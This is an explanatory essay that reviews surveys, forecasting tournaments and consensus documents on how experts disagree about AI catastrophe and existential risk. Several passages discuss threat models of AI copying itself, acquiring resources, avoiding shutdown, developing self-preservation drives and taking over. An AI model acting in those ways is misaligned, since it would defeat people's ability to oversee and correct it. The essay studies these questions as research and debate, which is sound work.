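Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report that neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the short term, so differences on that question can't explain much of the gap. Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and extinction. A couple of months of discussion, with a dozen other questions to answer, might not have been enough for them to absorb the subject.

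### Eight weeks on one question

The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The concerned experts had been recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism. Participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and debating online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

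They had to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than many writers do, as either extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, that left fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI systems rule over a large and prosperous human population would not count.

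The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The debate doesn't explain all of the fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Neither median represents a wider profession, since the institute chose the groups for their disagreement.

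The evidence counted against Alexander's explanation. The sceptics had spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events that would change their minds, mostly ones that would be settled by 2030. For each candidate, they estimated the probability of the event and the chance of catastrophe with and without it. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who starts at 25 per cent and gives some event a 20 per cent chance. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7 per cent. A comparable event for a sceptic who starts at 1 per cent would move him to 3.37 or 0.41 per cent. At least half of each group found a question roughly as informative as these, but such a question is still only 5 to 10 per cent as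 informative as an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theoretical arguments. If there were no such finding, the concerned group would become somewhat less worried, because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

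Arithmetic partly explains why the effect is so small. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12 per cent says that an event would raise her estimate to the concerned group's 20 per cent. Her current estimate must be at least the probability of the event multiplied by 20 per cent, so she can't give the event more than a 0.6 per cent chance. An event she thought 20 per cent likely could raise her estimate to 0.6 per cent at most. She must therefore consider any event that would bring her to the concerned group's estimate very unlikely, and a list of plausible events for the next seven years won't include one.

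The concerned group's forecasts had more room to fall, but the two groups' best cruxes were mostly about different things. The concerned group's were about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Neither group would change its forecasts much in response to near-term economic effects or most gains in AI's abilities, though these take up much of the public debate. Each group did find it highly informative whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect this is mainly because a sensible person's change of mind suggests new evidence, but conformity could also explain it.

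The groups were much closer about the very long run. The concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics a 30 per cent chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. Both groups typically gave a probability of about 90 per cent that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

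Much of this difference came from disagreements about how soon AI would far exceed humans at everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced system, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected more general habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

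Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued about that last difference. One said the concerned group had to rely on theory because it was predicting a break with history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good excuse for making them, and that an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade smart people with excellent records. He added that people in AI safety have more to lose by admitting a mistake, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. These are good reasons for the concerned group to doubt itself, but the one about failing to persuade people with excellent records depends on the superforecasters' record being as good on AI as it is on other subjects.

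"Sceptic" is also a slightly misleading name for the group that estimated the risk at 0.12 per cent. One member wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance.

Such stubbornness isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers generally about joint projects with their opponents. About 34 per cent reported some change of belief, 24 per cent reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

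### Familiarity and concern

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, attributes more of the disagreement to ignorance. He emailed 1,090 people, mainly authors from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and said how well they knew eight technical terms, four of them from AI safety.

The answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people who expected future AI to have no goals of its own also tended to think that we can always turn off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They tended to want AGI sooner. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

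These clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps. Of all respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Because these shares total 120 per cent, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since people can exaggerate a real risk, but holding both fits neither cluster.

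Most respondents knew little of the safety literature. Field found that 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Field overstates the result in his abstract, where he writes that only 21 per cent had heard of the concept. That figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

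People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Squared, that means familiarity with the term is associated with about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Comparing percentages can make the link between familiarity and opinion look stronger. Among people who knew "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

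Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety. A job in AI safety would make people both more familiar with its terms and more worried. About 9 per cent of the respondents had such a job, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

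Field's own experiment gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the Wired article. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, however, and the sceptics who spent 80 hours on the institute's project are better evidence that people can learn the arguments and remain unconvinced.

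Even if learning about AI safety makes people worry, the worry could be mistaken. People who can explain the twelve astrological houses are more likely than others to believe in astrology, just as people who can explain how vaccines work are more likely to trust vaccines, but only the second group is right. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could argue from this that fear of AI comes from not understanding it, but that inference would be just as weak.

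### The 2026 expert panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of its ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years. They gave estimates for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

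The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' estimates made without any such assumption. It also introduced forecasts by four leading AI models.

| Median chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
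| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute summarises the risk under rapid progress as roughly five times the risk under slow progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk is more than twelve times as high. Panellists on both sides thought faster progress was more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting first.

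In 2022 the AI experts in the tournament put the chance of nearly the same event by 2100 at 12 per cent. The later figure of 5 per cent came from a different group of people, which could easily account for the fall, so it doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

The experts saw a 2 per cent chance of this catastrophe by 2050, but a 62 per cent chance that AI would by then have caused at least one event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters put the chance of such an event at 70 per cent, and the public put it at 35 per cent. Superforecasters were the less worried group in 2022, but they were slightly more worried than the experts about harm on this smaller scale. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

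The institute's first question to the panel about the likelihood of rapid progress was muddled. It asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, pointed out that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities that a scenario would come true, and the institute agreed to correct this. He also doubted that the answers were probabilities at all, because a person can be sure that 30 per cent of the panel will choose a scenario without thinking it 30 per cent likely.

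The forecasts by AI models also need some caution. By July 2026 one model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still have to learn how far this success carries over to less ordinary ones. Whether AI will cause mass death is a very unusual question. The four models' estimates for 2050 also differed, ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent.

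### An essay by two opposing teams

*AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* both came out in April 2025. At a two-day workshop that July, members of both teams tried to find something about the near future on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised that they couldn't. Their November article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points of agreement.

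Much of it depends on what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do almost everything those humans do, but faster and more cheaply.

| What both teams accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| 1. Until strong AGI exists, AI is a normal technology that spreads gradually. | The *AI 2027* team thinks it might stop being normal somewhat before that point. |
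| 2. Strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal at all. | The *AI 2027* team thinks it more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor think building it would require slow feedback from the real world. |
| 3. AI will probably match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. | How far a high score carries over to real work. |
| 4. In 2029 AI may still botch simple errands such as booking a flight, and strong AGI probably won't have arrived. | The *AI 2027* team expects developers to fix such failures within about ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. |
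| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet. | Whether something far more important will quickly follow. |
| 6. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. | Whether other methods of control could hold a superhuman system. The *AI 2027* team expects them to fail. |
| 7. Current AI must not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. | The *AI 2027* team might hand over some responsibilities one day, after rigorous proof of safety. |
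| 8. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits, and whistleblowers need protection. | Nothing stated. |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to track AI. | Nothing stated. |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good. | Nothing stated. |
| 11. Rapid self-improvement by AI in secret would be dangerous. | Whether self-improvement would lead to an explosion in abilities or run into bottlenecks outside the lab. |

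The fourth point was the largest concession for the *AI 2027* team. Its three authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, so they only narrowly agreed that it would probably not arrive before 2029. The policy points required smaller concessions from both sides because they are broad. It is easier to favour "transparency" than to agree on which companies must publish what, and the essay endorses no particular bill. Still, in the essay two of the best-known critics of p(doom) support audits of frontier developers, and people whom others call doomers agree that businesses should adopt AI.

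Both teams expect AI to beat the benchmarks, so a new record on one is little evidence for either side. Whether high-scoring systems can replace people at work would be better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* recalls an interview in which Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

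Automating AI research would also test the two views. The *AI 2027* team expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates this research, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. If AI did all the research and progress sped up only modestly, the *AI 2027* team would lose its main argument. Partial automation would be harder to interpret, and one reader asked what each side would conclude if AI did 60 or 70 per cent of the work and humans still supplied the new ideas. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) don't settle this in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, but they say they are working together on measurements that could distinguish the two futures early.

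### The objection to probabilities of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose using numerical estimates of existential risk to inform policy. They made the case in 2024 and reposted it in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026). They write that if they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take the figure seriously without seeing the evidence. In their view, a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic.

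The first method is induction from past cases, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. People have tried using animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, but neither helps anyone estimate the chance that developers will build superintelligent AI and lose control of it.

The second is deduction from a reliable theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Scientists can estimate the risk of asteroid impacts in a similar way, because asteroids obey well-understood physics. Nobody has such a theory of how AI will develop or how societies will react.

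That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that p(doom) serves to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They also argue that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricted the open release of AI models, for example, would owe an explanation to the people who lost out, and could not provide one just by citing a forecast of 10 per cent.

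They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, adds that the usual remedy for vague predictions is to set a deadline and wait, which is unsatisfactory when the prediction is that everyone will be dead. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable" but also that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

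Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, replies in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that politicians who hold hearings on AI risk already assume it is large enough to matter. He says it is better to state such assumptions openly, even if the experts and superforecasters are both wrong. This is a good argument for publishing the estimates, but it isn't evidence that they are accurate.

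Another reply is that policy doesn't need a precise figure. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argued that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance call for much the same response, which is to try to make the risk far smaller. That argument works only for someone who already accepts that the risk is not one in a million, and Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how that person knows. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team disputes the pair's broader approach, arguing against labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority.

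The objection is strongest against a costly policy justified only by someone's probability estimate. It has less force against audits and whistleblower protection, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support without relying on any estimate of extinction risk. The objection also applies to low estimates. The sceptics' 0.12 per cent is no better grounded in past cases or theory than the concerned group's 20 per cent, so a government can't use it to justify doing nothing.

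### Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow

Nobody can yet score the 2022 forecasts of extinction, but the same people also made shorter-term forecasts whose outcomes are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of them. AI did far better than participants had expected on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where it reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given these four outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. For the gold medal alone, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent.

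More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, which were also too slow. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly.

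This weakens the argument that the concerned group should defer to superforecasters because of their record, since superforecasters were less accurate than experts on AI. But it doesn't show that the concerned group is right. Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

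The expert panel's answers give a rough idea of how much it could matter if forecasts underestimate the speed of AI progress. If the panel's members became certain of rapid progress, then by their own figures the median chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 5 per cent to 10. That increase is serious for a policymaker, but it is small compared with the gap between the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, whose estimates differed by a factor of more than 160. Both groups already expected AI to surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. They disagreed about what goals such systems would have, whether they could kill everyone and what people would do to stop them, and an AI's gold medal in mathematics is poor evidence on any of these questions. Rapid progress can even make some people less pessimistic. Three concerned participants lowered their estimates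 because GPT-4 had made policymakers and the public pay attention.

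## What people who warn of catastrophe agree on

In surveys and interviews, frontier-risk advocates disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is and which kind most needs preventing. They agree much more about how a careful AI company should behave, though it is easier to agree on good practice than on a law. Politicians who talk about "the doomers" usually picture one camp with one forecast and one programme. Studies that compare concerned people with sceptics can leave the same impression, because they report a single median for each side.

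### A survey of summit guests

In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, surveyed people due to attend its Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers.

| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
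| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which there is a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those jobs include manual work, and some respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer-based jobs alone.

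The lowest estimate of the risk, 5 per cent, equals the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, so everyone at the summit was at least as worried as the median researcher. But someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent still expects humanity to avoid catastrophe this century, unlike someone who puts it at 95 per cent. Nine of the 59 people gave 70 per cent or more.

Respondents' answers varied partly because the question didn't say that AI had to be the cause. One respondent was thinking mostly of indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also had different ideas of disempowerment. One didn't count any future in which humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent and saw a significant chance of permanent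 disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has estimated that if AI took over, there would be about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within 300 years. Someone who accepted his estimate and put the chance of AI takeover at 25 per cent would put the chance of extinction by that route at about 6 per cent. Describing the summit's median as a one in four chance that AI kills everyone would misstate both the cause and the outcome.

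Survey respondents also rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each danger, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for AI-enabled human takeover, and the average rating was +0.78. The average for misaligned takeover, the scenario that critics of "doomers" usually have in mind, was −0.14, a slight lean towards less.

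That lean came almost entirely from people who gave even odds of AGI only by some date after 2032, and among them it was substantial. Those who gave 2032 or an earlier date tended to want more work on misaligned takeover. This is likely because someone who expects AGI in 2029 sees very little time to make it safe. Over a longer period, companies might solve much of the technical problem anyway, since an AI that ignores its instructions is a bad product. They have less commercial reason to stop a government or a chief executive from using obedient AI to seize power.

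People who expected AGI sooner tended to see a higher risk, but the correlation between date and risk was weak (−0.25). The two groups therefore differed in more than how frightened they were.

Answers of "less" are hard to interpret, as one critic of the survey pointed out. Some attendees may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more money for one danger means less for another. A person could think misaligned takeover is the greatest danger and still answer "less" because it already gets the most attention. The −0.14 result is therefore poor evidence that attendees no longer believe misaligned takeover is a danger.

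When respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, the top four were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth of 14, with 15 per cent choosing it. The survey didn't offer slowing or pausing AI as an option. One respondent wanted to add it and give it the highest rating, but it's unknown how many others would have done the same.

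Attendees also wrote memos for one another, in which they broadly agreed that voluntary safety commitments need stronger governance and independent oversight. They disagreed about how well alignment is going. Some thought developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour seen in recent models, while others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable models. They also disagreed about whether using AI to do alignment research is a workable strategy or, as some wrote, little more than building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

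### The other clusters

One critic objected that the guests came largely from a single intellectual cluster, centred on effective altruism and on shared offices where many of its members work. According to the critic, the organisers invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas, gave them memos by prominent members that urged more work on AI-enabled takeover, polled them, and then presented the results as what leaders in the field believe. The critic guessed that the cluster accounts for about 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

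An organiser agreed that the guests shared many beliefs, as one would expect at an event on existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed. The organisers recommended some memos at first but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes, and memos about the dangers of obedient AI were popular. The organiser said many people had probably answered the survey before reading any memos, but didn't have full data on this.

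The reply deals fairly well with the charge that the memos swayed people, but not with the charge of selection. Selection matters more for some results than others. If guests from one cluster gave estimates from 5 to 95 per cent, a broader sample would be unlikely to show less disagreement. But 43 of the 59 supported more work on AI-enabled takeover, and that support could easily be particular to this cluster.

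A second critic named several other clusters that also claim to care about existential risk:

- MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, and people who share its views.
- Pause AI, a campaign that tries to build public pressure for a halt to frontier development.
- Academic machine learning researchers who take the risk seriously.
- People around Anthropic, who, the critic said, look more favourably on racing to build advanced AI than the summit's main cluster does.
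- Researchers of social and multi-agent risks, who study dangers that arise when many AI systems, people and institutions interact. The critic belonged to this group and conceded that it is not yet well defined.

One attendee judged that about two and a half of these five clusters were decently represented at the summit. The second critic proposed the tougher test of whether the organisers had invited the few people in each cluster who most strongly oppose the consensus, such as Yudkowsky at MIRI. The critic expected the summit to do moderately well on this test.

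The clusters also differ on policy. MIRI wants frontier development to stop, as Pause AI does, while Anthropic builds frontier models itself.

### Seventeen earlier interviews

Similar divisions had appeared a few years earlier. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a researcher interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seven accepted some version of the misaligned takeover scenario, and two explicitly rejected it.

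Alex Turner, one of the two, argued that AI had not turned out like the genie in stories who twists every wish. Language models usually do what a person means, even when the request is only a few words. Turner thought an AI takeover was possible, but expected that if one happened, it would be because a human had asked for it.

Other interviewees described different catastrophes. Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running an economy that barely needed people, with humans eventually living in something like a wildlife preserve. Gillian Hadfield feared that banks, courts and other institutions would come to depend on AI that doesn't reliably follow social and legal rules, and that people would then stop trusting those institutions and the economy would collapse. Nora Belrose gave AI takeover about a 1 per cent chance and AI locking in extreme inequality about 5 per cent.

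These differences lead to opposite policies. Because Belrose feared that a small elite would control AI, she wanted developers to release powerful models openly so that everyone could have one. Another interviewee saw the misuse of openly released models as an existential threat. Both feared a catastrophe, but a rule against open release would reduce the danger that this interviewee feared while increasing the one that worried Belrose.

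Seven interviewees emphasised regulation as a way to prevent disaster, while two were unenthusiastic about it. Three wanted to slow AI development and one opposed this. Turner would have preferred AI to develop more slowly on its own, but regarded proposals for a pause as a panicked response to baseless technical arguments. The interviewees also disagreed about the movement's past mistakes. Some blamed it for supporting the leading AI companies and so encouraging a race, while others blamed it for demanding an unhelpful pause.

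These counts are rough because the interviewer didn't raise every topic with every person. The ten who didn't endorse misaligned takeover include people who never discussed it. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, but the interviewer approached several people there and none was available. The interviews probably understate the range of opinion, especially at its most pessimistic end.

### What AI companies should do

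People who disagree about what the catastrophe would be may still agree on precautions. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that companies trying to build AGI might adopt. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues report in *New Survey* that 51 replied and that, on average, 85 per cent of them supported each practice.

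The summary of the results highlights five practices that 98 per cent of respondents supported, which in a group of 51 means everyone but one person:

- assessing risks before releasing a model;
- testing models for dangerous capabilities;
- having outsiders audit a model before its release;
- restricting how people can use powerful models;
- red teaming, in which outside testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

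Two more practices, monitoring how people use a system and reviewing research for potential harms before publishing it, also had 98 per cent support. Separately, 49 of the 50 practices (also 98 per cent) each had support from more than half of respondents. Readers could mistakenly combine the two results into a claim that 98 per cent of experts support all 50 practices.

Experts who worked at AI companies supported the practices more strongly, with an average of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to +2, than academics (1.16) or people in civil society (1.36). But these company experts were hardly typical of the industry. Schuett and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and 11 of the 33 who agreed to be named worked at Google DeepMind.

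Practices that would involve the government tended to rank lower. Notifying a government body before releasing a powerful model ranked 46th of 50, and registering large training runs with one ranked 43rd. Reporting accidents to the authorities and to other companies ranked higher, at tenth. On average, respondents leaned towards agreement even on the least popular practices, but they more strongly supported companies checking their own models, or hiring someone to do so, than companies informing the state in advance.

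Two evaluators later reviewed the full paper for The Unjournal, which publishes assessments of research. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both rated it highly and thought it valuable for policy, though one evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest. Their praise is a reason to trust the work, but the survey still records what a selected group thought in 2023, the year GPT-4 came out.

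### Agreement by type of risk

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) later put more specific questions to a broader range of experts. Their 76 respondents specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction, or discrimination and bias, and many would not call themselves frontier-risk advocates. Respondents judged whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias.

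| Measure | Lowest agreement for any of the four risks | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70% | 86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62% | 87% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
| Filtering dangerous requests and answers | 51% | 84% |
| Limits, set by a third party, that trigger an immediate halt | 51% | 78% |

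Each of these measures had majority support for all four risks, but the level of support varied. Filtering might work well against one danger and much less well against another, so an expert on bias and an expert on weapons could reasonably rank it differently. The most drastic measure in the table, halting a company's work when a model crosses a limit, had clearly less support than reporting incidents.

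Uuk and colleagues' respondents rated independent audits less favourably than GovAI's did, 98 per cent of whom supported them. But GovAI asked what companies should do, while Uuk and colleagues asked what would work. A person might think a company should commission audits without being confident that they would prevent much harm.

### From a practice to a law

Neither survey shows that its experts would support a particular law. GovAI's statements were about what companies should do, not whether governments should force them to do it. Someone who thinks every AI company should have an independent audit could still oppose requiring audits by law, perhaps because the law would burden small firms or regulators would carry it out badly.

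Uuk and colleagues assumed in their survey that the measures would be legally required, that companies would carry them out well and that competent regulators would oversee them. This is a sensible way to find out which measures are worth having, but it excludes most of the reasons people give for opposing a bill. For example, a legislator who doubts that any regulator could supervise AI competently would have had to set that doubt aside to answer.

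In a hypothetical example, 100 experts agree that companies should commission audits before releasing powerful models. A senator drafts a bill that would make audits compulsory, let the government choose the auditors, and block the release of any model that fails. Of the 100 experts, 70 want audits to be compulsory. Of those 70, 49 want the government to choose the auditors, and 34 of those 49 would let a failed audit block a release. Only those 34 support everything in the bill. The other 66 could speak against it without changing their minds about audits, and the senator could still truthfully say that all 100 experts support audits.

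The bill would also have to specify which models it covers, what the auditors may inspect and what the penalties are, and each choice could lose it more supporters.

Companies have already adopted some of these practices without agreeing on rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts are still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

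### What 272 experts meant by a catastrophe

The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, produced some of the most alarming percentages in the debate. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts in AI risk answered up to three rounds of questions about 24 kinds of risk.

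The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. AI systems with dangerous capabilities came highest, at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent and the centralisation of power at 18 per cent. If companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, they estimated that five would still be above 10 per cent and all 24 would be above 5 per cent.

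These numbers depend heavily on the threshold. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to things such as democracy or privacy. A hurricane as costly as Katrina would qualify on financial losses alone, even though nearly everyone would survive it. The research team had planned to set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year.

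In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, by contrast, the median expert gave a 0.3 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. The two results are compatible, because this event would involve over 800 million deaths and the other could occur without any. A headline that put the Delphi figures next to a warning of extinction would mislead readers even if it quoted both accurately.

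The researchers didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and adding the 18 risks together wouldn't give it because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The panel had selection effects. Experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, and people tend to specialise in risks that worry them. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the team could track, 20 per cent completed the survey.

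The experts agreed most about who should act. For most of the 24 risks, they assigned the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought users and the general public were most exposed to harm and had much less responsibility for preventing it.

The AI risk experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. Their priorities also varied. When each expert picked the three risks that concerned them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 per cent of the lists.

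### How two consensus documents handle dissent

Large groups of experts have also written joint documents, and their agreement depends partly on what they leave out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on a conference that Singapore organised in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and campaigners who want much tighter control of AI.

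The organisers made agreement easier by limiting the document to technical research rather than policy research. They also chose research that rivals have reason to share, much as competing aircraft makers share information about accidents. A company that wants no new regulation and a campaigner who wants a treaty can both support better tests for dangerous capabilities. The writers circulated drafts and revised them to reflect "points of broad consensus", a process that tends to remove disputed points.

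In their conclusion, Casper and Mindermann report a high level of agreement on priorities but acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritise the research goals. Presumably the contributors agreed that everything on the list matters but not on what should come first. The document doesn't say who disagreed or over what, and it notes that contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers.

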